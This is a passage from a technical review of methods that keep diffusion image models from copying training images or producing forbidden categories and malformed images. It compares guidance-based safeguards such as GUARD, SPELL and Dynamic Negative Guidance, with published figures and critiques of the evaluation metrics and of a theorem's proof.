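Research on the problem took off in 2023, when *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, and *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, by Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues, showed that diffusion models can reproduce individual training images. Later work by Somepalli's group linked copying to duplicated images and captions, but duplication explained only part of the copying, and simple images and very specific captions also raised the risk. Also in 2023, Ryan Webster published the 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that most later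 tests use. Joo and colleagues count 112 of them as verbatim and 388 as template cases. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data with duplicates removed, makes far fewer verbatim copies but still makes template copies.

### How SSCD draws the line

Researchers usually test for memorised images with SSCD (self-supervised copy detection). A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers that changes little when the picture is moderately edited, and the SSCD score measures how similar two lists are. If the training image that a memorised prompt reproduces is known, researchers generate several pictures from the prompt and compare each with that image.

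*Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) says that, as a rule of thumb, a score above 0.5 suggests a copy. Zhao and colleagues required a score above 0.7 to include only clear cases. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, just 215 of Webster's 500 prompts met that threshold.

The similarity scale has no sharp boundary between copying a training image and sharing its style. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 images, it reproduced many of them, and the 95th percentile of similarity (the value that 5 per cent of outputs exceed) was 0.650. When they fine-tuned it on 100,000 images, the outputs shared the style of the training images but were not always copies, and the 95th percentile was 0.395.

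Jain and colleagues note that SSCD can give false alarms when a generated picture and a real one are textually very similar. It can also miss copies when nobody knows the source and the tester has to search the training set for the nearest neighbour. Gu and colleagues warn that such a search may overlook a copy that fills only a small part of the picture, so a new scene with a copied watermark could easily pass. For template copies, Joo and colleagues therefore also used masks to show which part of each template to compare, and counted a match if the pixels inside the mask were close enough.

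An average SSCD score can also hide individual copies. In one test by Joo and colleagues, a safeguard lowered the average to 0.363, but half of the four-image batches still contained at least one image scoring above 0.5.

### The attraction basin

Different starting noise normally gives different pictures for the same prompt, but with a memorised prompt, nearly every start can lead to the same training image. Jain and colleagues explain this with an attraction basin, an idea from dynamical systems. The basin of a training image is the set of noisy images, at each noise level, from which sampling with CFG will almost certainly end close to that image. They picture it as a funnel, wide at the start of sampling and narrower as the noise falls.

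The CFG formula suggests how a basin could form. Suppose the network, given the memorised prompt, predicts brightness 0.9 for a certain pixel whatever the noisy image looks like. CFG then adds λ(0.9 − D(x_t)) to the prompt-free estimate D(x_t). This term pushes the brightness up if the estimate is 0.3 and down if it is 1.0, and is zero only at 0.9. If the same happens at every pixel, the sampler moves towards the training image from almost anywhere. Later in sampling, a picture that already has a different composition no longer fits the memorised image, so the network presumably predicts other pictures that match the prompt.

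To find the edge of the basin, Jain and colleagues started sampling with λ = 0, so that the prompt had no effect, and switched CFG on at different steps. Their 50 sampling steps lower the noise level from 1,000 to 0, 20 at a time. For a prompt about a radio show by the musician St. Vincent, switching CFG on at level 779 or higher gave the memorised picture, but switching it on one step later, at 759, gave a new one.

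The program can also find the edge of the basin from the network's predictions. Yuxin Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that the distance between the prompted and prompt-free noise predictions, ‖ε_p − ε‖, is unusually large for memorised prompts. With λ = 0, this distance stays large inside the basin and drops sharply as the path leaves. The program can track it and turn CFG on after the distance reaches its first local minimum. This takes no extra time, because CFG needs both predictions anyway.

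The right moment varies. In the model fine-tuned on 10,000 images, the drop came at level 500 for every prompt. In the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, the level depended on both the prompt and the starting noise, and was about 800 in one example and 650 in another.

A prompt that takes effect very late can hardly shape the picture, so Jain and colleagues also propose opposite guidance, which sets the CFG factor to −λ until the drop. This moves the sampler away from the prompt, so it leaves the basin sooner. Unlike negative prompting, opposite guidance needs no second prompt.

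On the model fine-tuned on 10,000 images, delayed guidance reduced the 95th percentile of similarity from 0.650 to 0.286, while FID worsened from 16.8 to 19.8. Opposite guidance reduced similarity only to 0.381, but FID improved to 15.7. On Webster's 500 prompts for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, opposite guidance lowered average similarity from 0.551 to 0.261, but the 95th percentile fell only from 0.926 to 0.868, so about one output in twenty was still a near copy.

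Copying also has causes other than CFG. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the CFG factor to 1, which leaves the plain prompted estimate, average SSCD was still 0.571.

#### Why quality metrics mislead here

Copied training images affect the quality metrics themselves. Jain and colleagues compared seven safeguard settings on a model whose fine-tuning data repeated 200 images 200 times each. With one exception, FID worsened as average similarity to the training images fell, and it ranged from 106 without a safeguard to 140. If the reference images used to compute FID included the copied ones, that could explain part of the increase.

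Zhao and colleagues found the opposite effect when they measured FID against 10,000 images from LAION. As copying nearly disappeared on the verbatim prompts, FID improved from 243 to 158, perhaps because the outputs became more varied.

CLIP scores can mislead too. These papers report them as plain cosines, so 0.30 corresponds to 30 on the nudity benchmark's scale. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, verbatim copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.346 on average, while the images it generated from a sample of training captions scored 0.299. A safeguard that lowers the score from 0.346 to 0.299 may therefore only have returned it to the model's usual level.

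### Changing the prompt or the starting noise

An early method by Somepalli's group adds random words to the prompt, which weakens the prompt's link with the training image but also makes the prompt less accurate. Wen and colleagues instead adjust the prompt's embedding until ‖ε_p − ε‖, the size of the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt, falls below a chosen target, and then sample as usual. A lower target produces fewer copies, but the images match the prompt less closely.

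Hyeonggeun Han and colleagues (2025) change the starting noise rather than the prompt. They look for a start where the prompt pulls less strongly, so that the path can leave the basin earlier. One version optimises the noise for each picture, and another adjusts a whole batch together. Zhao and colleagues measured 12.1 seconds per picture with this search on Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 7.6 without a safeguard, and more than twice the memory use.

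### Reducing attention to trigger words

Cross-attention is the part of the network that connects the picture with the prompt. For each location in the latent, it gives every token (a word or part of a word) a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network combines information from the tokens in those proportions.

When a prompt triggers a memorised image, the model often gives a few tokens far more attention than usual. Jie Ren and colleagues (2024) found such spikes at the end-of-text token and the padding after it. Their method blocks attention to these positions and shifts it to the start token.

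Zhao and colleagues found that this rule doesn't fit every type of copy. In verbatim cases, other tokens had spikes too, some larger than the end token's. In template cases on Stable Diffusion 2.0, the end token received less attention in the early steps than it did for an ordinary prompt, so suppressing it there could be counterproductive.

Their own method looks for spikes in each prompt at every step. It records the highest weight M_i that token i receives at any location and calculates how unusual this is:

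Z_i = (M_i − mean) / standard deviation

If Z_i exceeds a threshold τ, the program multiplies the token's attention logits by a factor α. Logits are the raw scores that a softmax turns into attention weights. For example, two tokens with logits 4 and 1 receive 95 and 5 per cent of the attention. Multiplying the first logit by α = 0.5 changes the split to 73 and 27 per cent.

The method is less selective than "surgical" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Zhao and colleagues give τ = 3 as an example, but for verbatim copies they searched values between 0.01 and 0.05 when using attention reduction alone. At those values, a token counts as a spike even if its peak is barely above average.

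Their full method, Guidance Using Attractive-Repulsive Dynamics (GUARD), adds negative guidance. Let ε⁺ be the noise prediction for the same prompt with reduced attention. The sampler uses

ε + s (ε⁺ − ε) − r (ε_p − ε)

The s term pulls sampling towards the prediction made with reduced attention, and the r term pushes it away from the ordinary prompted prediction, which leads to a copy of the training image. Pushing away without a new target can make images incoherent, so the s term also protects quality.

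The table gives average SSCD for prompts that scored above 0.7 without a safeguard. For each method, Zhao and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest SSCD among those whose CLIP score stayed within about 15 per cent of a reference value.

| Method | Verbatim, SD 1.4 | Template, SD 1.4 | Template, SD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Random words | 0.328 | 0.617 | 0.543 |
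| Prompt embedding (Wen) | 0.115 | 0.545 | 0.260 |
| Fixed attention rule (Ren) | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.356 |
| Starting noise (Han) | 0.191 | 0.479 | 0.401 |
| Reduced attention alone | 0.109 | 0.530 | 0.193 |
| GUARD | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

Most methods nearly eliminate verbatim copies, but template copies on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are much harder to prevent. Even with the best method, their average similarity is close to 0.5. The ranking of methods also depends on which network measures similarity. On these template prompts, changing the starting noise scores better than GUARD on SSCD, but GUARD does better on similarity to the nearest training image in DINO features, with 0.782 against 0.832.

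GUARD takes 11.0 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Reduced attention alone takes 7.8 seconds, hardly more than generating with no safeguard. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the negative term doesn't lower SSCD any further, but it improves FID from 246 to 213.

Stable Diffusion 3 shows less memorisation, at least with prompts collected for older models. Only 39 of the 500 prompts scored above 0.3, and GUARD reduced their average score from 0.337 to 0.168.

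### Spreading attention and strengthening the prompt

Most of these methods weaken the prompt's influence, but Joo and colleagues try to strengthen the prompt's content while breaking its link with one training image. In the first 5 of 50 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4, their method spreads each token's attention over neighbouring tokens with a Gaussian curve of width σ. Throughout sampling, it also doubles attention to the prompt's words and divides attention to the padding by ten. It leaves the end token at normal strength because it carries useful context.

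Suppose all the attention falls on one word in the middle of a long prompt. With σ = 1, spreading the attention leaves 40 per cent of it on that word, and doubling raises this to 80 per cent. The word then has less influence than before, although the prompt's words together have twice as much. With σ = 4, the word has only 20 per cent after doubling.

Doubling can help the picture follow the prompt. For a pillow with a blue guitar on it, the sampler drew a blue guitar with doubling, but a brown guitar on a blue pillow without it.

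In a test of the components, changing the weights of words and padding prevented most of the copying, and spreading mainly recovered some of the lost fit to the prompt. Without any safeguard, average SSCD was 0.547 and the CLIP score was 0.303. Reweighting alone reduced SSCD to 0.205 and the CLIP score to 0.260. Adding spreading left SSCD almost the same, at 0.209, but raised the CLIP score to 0.269.

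Joo and colleagues tested whether their intervention works only by weakening guidance. In a variant of the method that kept the original guidance direction but used the new strength, SSCD fell only from 0.547 to 0.499. With the new direction at the original strength, it fell to 0.343. A large ‖ε_p − ε‖ is therefore a useful warning sign, but shrinking it is not enough to prevent memorisation.

#### Comparing methods at similar SSCD

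Joo and colleagues ran six methods on Webster's 500 prompts, generating ten pictures per prompt. The table shows one setting per method, chosen so that the SSCD values are fairly close. ImageReward is a model that predicts which pictures people prefer, and higher scores are better.

| Method on SD 1.4 | SSCD | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.5439 | 0.3012 | −0.014 |
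| Random words | 0.2728 | 0.2405 | −0.550 |
| Fixed attention rule (Ren) | 0.2662 | 0.2632 | −0.251 |
| Prompt embedding (Wen) | 0.2527 | 0.2644 | −0.334 |
| Opposite guidance (Jain) | 0.2396 | 0.2409 | −0.664 |
| Starting noise (Han) | 0.2265 | 0.2647 | −0.352 |
| Spread and strengthen (Joo), σ = 4 | 0.2265 | 0.2731 | −0.237 |

Two methods have the same SSCD, so their CLIP scores can be compared directly. Spreading and strengthening attention gives a CLIP score of 0.2731, against 0.2647 for changing the starting noise. The same five researchers developed both methods, so they probably knew how to tune the older one.

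The lead is small compared with how much both methods reduce the original CLIP score of 0.3012. When Joo and colleagues reran their method with different hardware and software, SSCD rose to 0.2348 and the CLIP score fell to 0.2706, a drop about a third as large as the lead. They didn't test GUARD, and its published CLIP scores start from a different baseline, so their method and GUARD still need to be tested together.

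Opposite guidance does much worse here than in the original paper. At this level of SSCD, its images match the prompt about as poorly as those made by adding six random words to the prompt.

Settings don't transfer well to other models. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, σ = 1 reduced SSCD from 0.295 to 0.209, while the CLIP score fell only from 0.264 to 0.258. With σ = 4, the CLIP score fell to 0.221 and ImageReward fell from −0.43 to −1.08. Joo and colleagues also tried a milder version, without further tuning, on DeepFloyd IF, a pixel-based model. Template matches fell from 56 to 29 out of 144 pictures, but ImageReward fell from 0.40 to 0.11.

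### Finding the copied part

Changing a whole picture does needless damage if only part of it is a copy. Trajectory-Aware Curvature Observation (TACO), Gu and colleagues' method, maps the copied regions and concentrates an existing safeguard there.

The map comes from the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt. For each number in the latent, the program estimates how sharply this difference changes with that number. A sharp change of the right sign means that the prompt restricts the number to a narrow range of values, as one would expect in a copied region. The signal is strongest near the end of sampling, so TACO combines maps from the last two of 50 steps and smooths them along the outlines in the picture.

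Gu and colleagues compared the maps with masks of the copied regions. On partial copies from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) averaged 0.942, compared with 0.922 for the best earlier method. Marking the whole picture as copied would score 0.563, because the copied regions are large. The researchers chose the cut-off for a "copied" region using the same pictures they scored, so overlap on new pictures may be somewhat lower.

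TACO splits the safeguard's correction into two parts. It keeps the part that directly advances the safeguard's objective and uses the map to shift the rest towards the copied regions without changing its overall size. For methods that have no such objective, like delayed guidance, TACO weakens CFG in the copied regions and adds a small correction of its own.

Adding TACO improved the overall trade-off between SSCD and CLIP score for all four safeguards that Gu and colleagues tested, on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. The gain varied by safeguard. On version 1.4, every setting of the per-picture starting-noise method with TACO beat at least one setting without it, meaning it was no worse on either score and better on at least one. The same was true of five of seven settings for the batch version and only two of seven for delayed guidance.

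The program can only make the map at the end of a run, so it has to generate one picture and then start again with steering. Gu and colleagues made one map per prompt and reused it for ten pictures, which added 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to each. A user who wants a single picture would have to wait for the whole first run, about 2.4 seconds on a card that normally takes one second per picture. Reusing the map also assumes that the copied region stays in the same place when the starting noise changes.

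### Shielding known training images

None of the methods above needs the training images during sampling, although researchers need them to measure success. Other safeguards compare the developing picture with the training images. Anti-memorisation guidance, which Chen Chen, Daochang Liu and Chang Xu introduced in 2024, searches for the training image nearest to the denoiser's estimate. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, it adjusts the CFG factor based on that image, uses the image's caption as a negative prompt, and pushes the estimate away from the image.

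SPELL moves the estimate out of a ball around each protected image and needs no captions. Kirchhof and colleagues used it to protect all 1.2 million ImageNet training images and then generated 50,000 pictures. They identify the model as EDMv2 in the results table but as MDTv2 in the text. Both models make ImageNet pictures from class labels.

Checking every training image at every step would take too long, so the program divides the latent space into cells and searches only the nearest few. Searching more cells misses fewer neighbours but takes longer.

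| Cells searched | Pictures inside a ball | Precision | Recall | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SPELL | 7.60% | 0.792 | 0.242 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 1.08% | 0.792 | 0.181 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 0.33% | 0.777 | 0.162 | 7.79 |
| 10 | 0.16% | 0.768 | 0.160 | 13.54 |

With ten cells, the number of pictures inside a ball falls from 3,800 to 80. Precision drops only slightly, but recall drops by a third. Kirchhof and colleagues expected some loss because some of the separate validation images they used to measure recall lie inside the balls. SPELL may also disturb runs that would have left a ball without help, since it reacts to the blurry early estimates as well as to the finished picture.

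Generate-and-discard looks better in this case. If 7.6 per cent of pictures are too close to a training image, each kept picture takes 1.08 runs on average. Steering runs the ten-cell search at every step, adding about 0.2 seconds each time, while generate-and-discard needs only one search per finished picture. The total would be about 2.9 seconds per kept picture, instead of 13.5 with steering, and the kept pictures would stay in the same proportions relative to one another. Steering is more useful for a memorised prompt, where almost every run ends in a copy, but the ImageNet experiment didn't include such prompts.

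Kim and colleagues tested Safety-Guided Flow, which also pushes away from example images, on a model made to memorise Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Steering lowered the 95th percentile of similarity from 0.437 to 0.328. Even without steering, at least 95 per cent of outputs scored below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the result is better evidence that steering reduces general resemblance than that it prevents close copies.

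Jain and colleagues got a similar reduction without using the training images. On a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on Imagenette, they turned CFG on at level 700, and the 95th percentile of similarity fell from 0.370 to 0.302 while FID improved from 43.4 to 38.9. Waiting until level 600 reduced similarity to 0.276 but worsened FID to 45.7. The two Imagenette models started from different similarity levels, so these results don't show which method works better.

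### Deciding which prompts to treat

Delayed and opposite guidance work only if the program has detected that a prompt is memorised, because an ordinary prompt has no basin to leave. Jain and colleagues suggest either checking ‖ε_p − ε‖ at the first step or generating each picture twice and using the first run to test for memorisation.

*Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) tested this warning sign on three versions of Stable Diffusion. At the last step, a memorised prompt had a larger distance than an ordinary one in 91 to 92 per cent of pairs. At early steps, when a warning is most useful, the distance separated memorised prompts from ordinary ones less well on two of the three models. The scale of the distance also differed between models, so each needs its own threshold.

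Joo and colleagues tested their safeguard with such a detector choosing which prompts to treat. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of ordinary prompts, the detector caught 289 of the 500 memorised ones. Average SSCD on the memorised prompts fell from 0.549 to 0.348, compared with 0.208 when every prompt was treated. A looser threshold caught 81 per cent of memorised prompts and lowered SSCD to 0.278, but it also flagged 20 per cent of ordinary prompts.

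In normal use, most prompts the detector flags would be harmless. If 100 of 100,000 prompts were memorised, the detector would flag about 58 of them at the stricter threshold, along with 4,995 ordinary ones. So the safeguard's effect on ordinary prompts matters even with a detector.

The alternative is to treat every prompt. Zhao and colleagues applied reduced attention, without GUARD's negative term, to 200 ordinary prompts and found no statistically significant change in SSCD, CLIP score or FID. But when Joo and colleagues treated 16 ordinary prompts on DeepFloyd IF, ImageReward fell from 0.59 to 0.30, about as much as it did on the memorised prompts, although 16 prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

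## Keeping a whole category out

The easiest categories to test are the classes of a labelled dataset, because researchers know what mix of images the sampler should produce. MNIST, for example, contains the ten digits in nearly equal numbers, so if a sampler has to leave out zeros, each of the other nine digits should make up about 11 per cent of its output.

An image can be out of category because it shows a digit the developer has forbidden, such as a zero, or because it shows no real digit, such as a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9. A classifier with ten labels has to assign one of them even to a blended shape, so counting forbidden images doesn't measure how many blends the generator produces.

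### Dynamic Negative Guidance

Dynamic Negative Guidance, the method of Koulischer and colleagues, weights its push away from the forbidden class by the odds u/(1 − u), where u is the probability that the current run will end in that class. Ordinary classifiers work poorly on noisy images, so the method estimates u by running two networks at every step, one trained on all the classes and the other only on the forbidden one.

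The sampler adds fresh noise at each step, so the next array x_s is a random draw around a predicted mean. Let m be the general network's prediction of that mean and m_f the forbidden-class network's prediction. After drawing x_s, the program updates u with Bayes' rule:

u_new = u_old × exp(−(‖x_s − m_f‖² − ‖x_s − m‖²) / (2b²))

Here b is the standard deviation of the fresh noise. If x_s lands closer to m_f than to m, u rises, and if it lands closer to m, u falls. For example, suppose x_s is a single number, with m = 0, m_f = 0.2, b = 0.1 and a current u of 0.1. If x_s is 0.15, the exponent is 1 and u rises to 0.27. If x_s is −0.05, the exponent is −3 and u falls to 0.005.

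With real images, u tends to fall much further than it rises. When a picture is turning into a seven, a network that has learned only zeros predicts it very badly, so u drops sharply. When the picture is turning into a zero, the general network predicts it well too, because it has also learned zeros, so the two means nearly agree and u hardly rises.

To correct for this, Koulischer and colleagues multiply the difference in squared distances by a temperature τ between 0 and 1, which reduces random swings. With τ = 0.2, the two outcomes above would change u from 0.1 to either 0.12 or 0.055. They also add a small offset, δ/(2b²), to the exponent, so that u rises slowly when the networks agree. For a clearly allowed picture, the networks differ so much that the offset has little effect.

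The program also keeps u between a minimum and a maximum. Without the upper limit, an exponent of 1 would raise a u of 0.5 to 1.36. The weight u/(1 − u) would then be negative, and the sampler would move towards the forbidden class. The lower limit is useful because each update multiplies the old value, so an estimate that fell almost to zero early on might not recover in time.

After these changes, u is no longer a true probability. In both datasets, about a tenth of the images belong to the forbidden class, so u should start at 0.1. The researchers started it at 0.25 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR10. They also multiplied the weight by a strength of around 5, although the theoretical value is 1. With these settings, the first push was about 15 times as strong as the exact one on MNIST and about half as strong on CIFAR10.

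### Results on MNIST and CIFAR10

Koulischer and colleagues removed one class at a time, using the digits 0 to 3 from MNIST and airplanes, cars, birds and cats from CIFAR10. They calculated FID by comparing 10,240 generated images with the training data, excluding the forbidden class. They used a classifier to count how many forbidden images remained and how often each of the other classes appeared. They measured class balance as the KL divergence between the ideal class shares and the generated ones.

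This divergence can also reflect leftover forbidden images. If 3 per cent of the output is still zeros and the other digits share the rest equally, the divergence of the ideal shares from the generated ones is about 0.03. It is also about 0.03 if no zeros remain but ones and sevens rise to 15 per cent each while twos and fives fall to 7 per cent each. The researchers therefore varied the strength of each method and plotted both FID and the divergence against the share of forbidden images.

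When few forbidden images remained, Dynamic Negative Guidance had better FID and class balance than negative prompting and SLD for all eight classes. FID worsened for every method as the forbidden class disappeared. The researchers published these results only as curves, so the size of the lead is hard to state.

SLD did better when some unwanted images were acceptable. In the airplane test, a gentle setting of SLD gave the best FID, but about 3 per cent of the images were still airplanes, down from 10 per cent. Koulischer and colleagues suspect that SLD benefits from giving each number in the array its own weight, which lets it remove local details, while their own method uses one weight for the whole image.

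Dynamic Negative Guidance didn't fully preserve the proportions of the allowed classes either. When it was used to remove zeros, the digits that look least like zeros, ones and sevens, appeared too often, while twos and fives appeared too rarely. The guidance therefore seems to suppress digits that resemble a zero as well as zeros themselves.

The method leaves the original model unchanged, but in these tests it needed a second network trained on the forbidden class. With a text-to-image model, a developer can run the same network with a negative prompt instead.

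### Removing Chihuahuas with example images

Kim and colleagues tried to remove a class using only example photographs. Their model makes ImageNet pictures from class labels, and a classifier guides each run towards the requested class. They requested 50 pictures of each of the 1,000 classes while pushing the sampler away from the Chihuahuas in ImageNet's validation set. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested class, along with precision and recall.

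| Method | Chihuahuas recognised | Other 999 classes recognised | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SPELL | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Safe Denoiser | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Both methods eliminated recognisable Chihuahuas, and precision and recall fell only moderately. But the results for the other 999 classes, which Kim and colleagues give only in an appendix, are much worse. The classifier recognised the requested class in 14 per cent of these pictures with the Safe Denoiser and 1 per cent with SPELL, down from 76 per cent. ImageNet has about 120 classes of dog, so ruining every dog and nothing else would have lowered the figure only to about 67 per cent.

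The absence of Chihuahuas is weak evidence of selective removal. At SPELL's success rate of 1 per cent, 50 requests for any class would produce an average of 0.5 recognisable pictures, so general damage could explain why no Chihuahuas appeared. The Safe Denoiser suppressed Chihuahuas more than other classes, because at a success rate of 14 per cent, 50 requests would have produced about seven recognisable pictures. Precision does not capture most of the damage, because a picture can count as realistic even if it shows the wrong thing.

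Kim and colleagues show sample pictures in which a generator using the Safe Denoiser still produces churches, garbage trucks and sharks when asked. They conclude that the method preserves performance on unrelated classes, but the average accuracy contradicts this.

The settings may explain some of the damage. SPELL used a radius of 300 on images of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour channels. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual, the ball around each Chihuahua image includes any image that typically differs from it by up to 0.68 per value, about a third of the full range. Many unrelated photographs are probably that close. The Safe Denoiser ran without the threshold it uses with text prompts, so it could steer every image.

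### Removing female faces

In another experiment, steering was too weak to keep women out. Kim and colleagues used a model trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits, and a negation set of 1,000 photographs of women. They generated 1,000 faces with each method. A classifier labelled 64.0 per cent of the faces female without steering, 55.6 per cent with the Safe Denoiser and 53.1 per cent with SPELL.

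Kim and colleagues present this partly as a way to reduce the model's bias towards female faces, and an even split would be a good result for that purpose. But excluding the category would mean generating none, and the Safe Denoiser removed only about an eighth of the female faces.

The Safe Denoiser improved FID, measured against 1,000 photographs of men, from 109.07 to 96.57. Part of this gain may come from generating more male faces. SPELL worsened FID to 130.52, and Kim and colleagues report that its pictures often had artefacts.

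One reason for the small effect is again the weight, which could not exceed 0.05 in this experiment. The exact weight at the start of sampling is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8.

A larger weight might not solve the problem, because examples give a poor direction for such a broad category. The average of many women's portraits is a blurred face that looks much like the average of all portraits. As with nudes, the nearest examples may resemble the picture mainly in pose or background, so pushing away from them might not change the sex of the face.

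A network that has learned the forbidden class, as in Dynamic Negative Guidance, could give a better direction, but Kim and colleagues didn't compare against that method. Generate-and-discard would also work well here, removing every face that the classifier labels female at about 2.8 runs per kept face.

### Images that belong to no class

Steering might also create blends if it moves an image only partway out of a forbidden class, just as half the exact weight turned a nearly white estimate grey in the one-pixel example.

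Diffusion models also make blends without steering. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues trained a model on pictures that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and it sometimes drew two of the same shape. Another model, trained on photographs of hands, produced hands with extra or missing fingers.

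They explain these errors by mode interpolation, in which the model produces something between two modes, or clusters of training data. In tests with points in a plane, blends appeared only between neighbouring clusters. The true score changes sharply in the gap between clusters, but the network learns a smoother version, so it pushes samples out of the gap too weakly. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) also attributes blends to an overly smooth score, and notes that researchers still lack reliable ways to measure them in natural images.

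The sampler can also contribute to blends. Suppose a pixel is black (−1) or white (+1) with equal chance, and its noisy value is exactly 0. The denoiser returns 0, and the deterministic sampling step leaves the value at 0, so the pixel ends up grey. Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* that a deterministic sampler can get stuck near the midpoint between two clusters even when the score is exact. Fresh noise helps the sampler escape, and in their experiments a few noisy steps reduced the number of blends.

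However, only a tiny share of runs can end in the gap when the score is exact, because deterministic and noisy samplers then produce the same overall distribution. Errors in the learned score or large sampling steps presumably make the problem more common.

#### Steering away from blends

Aithal and colleagues detect blends by measuring how much the denoiser's estimate fluctuates near the end of sampling. On synthetic data, discarding the images with large fluctuations removed over 95 per cent of blends and kept 96 per cent of valid images.

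Dynamic Guidance, which is unrelated to Dynamic Negative Guidance, tries to prevent blends during sampling. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) use a classifier to find the most probable class at each step and steer towards it, so the target class can change as the picture develops. The method reduced invalid images by 74 and 73 per cent on two datasets of simple shapes and by 45 per cent on hands.

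On ImageNet, the method raised precision from 0.53 to 0.77 but lowered recall from 0.61 to 0.52. Some classes also appeared too often, so the method changes the proportions of the remaining images as well as removing blends.

*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Intrinsic Quenching, which needs no class labels or second network. The method estimates in how many independent ways a picture could vary. A hand whose number of fingers is still uncertain could vary in more ways than an ordinary hand.

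To make this estimate, the program adds a little noise to the denoiser's current picture and measures how badly the network predicts that noise. If the error is unusually large, the sampler moves the picture in the direction that reduces the error. The table shows the share of pictures that people judged to be malformed.

| Method | MNIST | Hands | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.3% | 29.3% | 8.2% |
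| Dynamic Guidance | 23.6% | 29.7% | 9.8% |
| Intrinsic Quenching | 10.2% | 9.0% | 4.2% |

Dynamic Guidance did not help with hands in this test, although Triaridis and colleagues had found a large benefit on the same dataset. The two groups used different models and samplers, so the method's success may depend on the setup.

For hands, Intrinsic Quenching worsened FID slightly, from 16.3 to 16.6. But people chose its pictures as among the best 68 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the unsteered model. Two measures of variety fell slightly.

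The method was less effective on SDXL. In a test with 64 images, using a prompt that often produced deformed hands, the share of malformed pictures fell from 77.1 to 53.1 per cent. Sobieski and colleagues could correct individual pictures by adjusting the settings, but found no single setting that worked for all of them.

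## When during sampling to steer

The methods described so far act at very different times. SLD applies no correction for up to the first 15 of about 50 steps. The Safe Denoiser instead steers only early, from t = 1 (pure noise) to t = 0.78, according to Kim and colleagues' Safety-Guided Flow paper. DSC starts to weaken its correction only after 72 per cent of the steps.

### How a run settles on an image

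Early steps settle a picture's layout and subject, and late steps settle its details, because large differences between possible pictures remain detectable under more noise than small ones. Suppose a run is equally likely to end at either of two latents, m or −m, and let a = α_t‖m‖/σ_t be the ratio of image signal to noise. If the run ends at m, the log-odds of m over −m at step t average 2a², with a standard deviation of 2a. At a = 0.1, the probability of m is usually between 0.45 and 0.56, so the outcome is still almost undecided. At a = 3, the probability is almost always above 0.99.

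Two pictures with different subjects might have latents 100 apart, so ‖m‖ is 50 and a reaches 1 when α_t/σ_t is 0.02. Two pictures that differ only in the pattern on a shirt might have latents 2 apart, so ‖m‖ is 1 and a doesn't reach 1 until α_t/σ_t is 1, when the signal and the noise are equally strong.

A critical window is a narrow interval of sampling in which the sampler fixes a feature of the final image (*Critical windows*, 2024). For two Gaussian clusters, *Blink of an eye* (2025) places the window around the point where a ≈ 1 and shows that its width doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The critical window is the part of sampling in which negative guidance determines the outcome.

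A push at the last step changes the image directly, while an early push works by leading the network towards a different picture. With flow matching and 50 equal steps, adding δ to the denoiser's estimate at the first step moves the array by only 0.02 δ. Every later step shrinks that shift, and none of it would remain at the end if the network's later estimates stayed the same.

In a test with Munch's *The Scream*, Kim and colleagues got sharp portraits of Barbie without Munch's style when they steered only from t = 1.0 to 0.8. As they extended the window towards t = 0.05, the shapes and background became increasingly distorted.

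### The critical-window theorem

Kim and colleagues support early steering with a theorem based on barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots away from obstacles. A barrier function h is positive in the safe set, negative in the unsafe set and zero on the boundary. The sampler follows the model's own drift plus a push of strength λ along the gradient of the Safety-Guided Flow potential. The theorem makes two assumptions about the region near the boundary, where |h| ≤ δ:

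- The push points away from the unsafe set, so it raises h at a rate of at least μλ, where μ is a positive constant.
- The model's own drift is weak there. It changes h at a rate of at most L|h|, which is zero on the boundary itself.

Let u measure progress through sampling, starting from 0 at pure noise, and let T be a deadline. The theorem states that h will be at least δ at the deadline if

G(0) h_start + μ ∫ G(u) λ(u) du ≥ δ, with G(u) = exp(∫ L(v) dv)

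The first integral runs from 0 to T and the second from u to T. Since G(u) is largest at the start, a fixed amount of push adds most to the left-hand side when applied early, so Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier is better. They also assume that after the deadline the drift won't carry a safe path back into the unsafe set, so steering can stop.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A schedule that maximises the left-hand side gives the strongest guarantee but may not produce the fewest unsafe images, and the formula doesn't include image quality. The appendix's upper bound on h, meant to show when steering must fail, doesn't follow, because the first assumption sets only a minimum on the effect of the push.

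A more serious problem is that the proof assumes h changes at a rate of at least L h + μλ. This is correct on the unsafe side, where the drift can at worst make h more negative. On the safe side, the drift can pull h down towards zero, so the correct bound is −L h + μλ, and later pushes have more effect than earlier ones.

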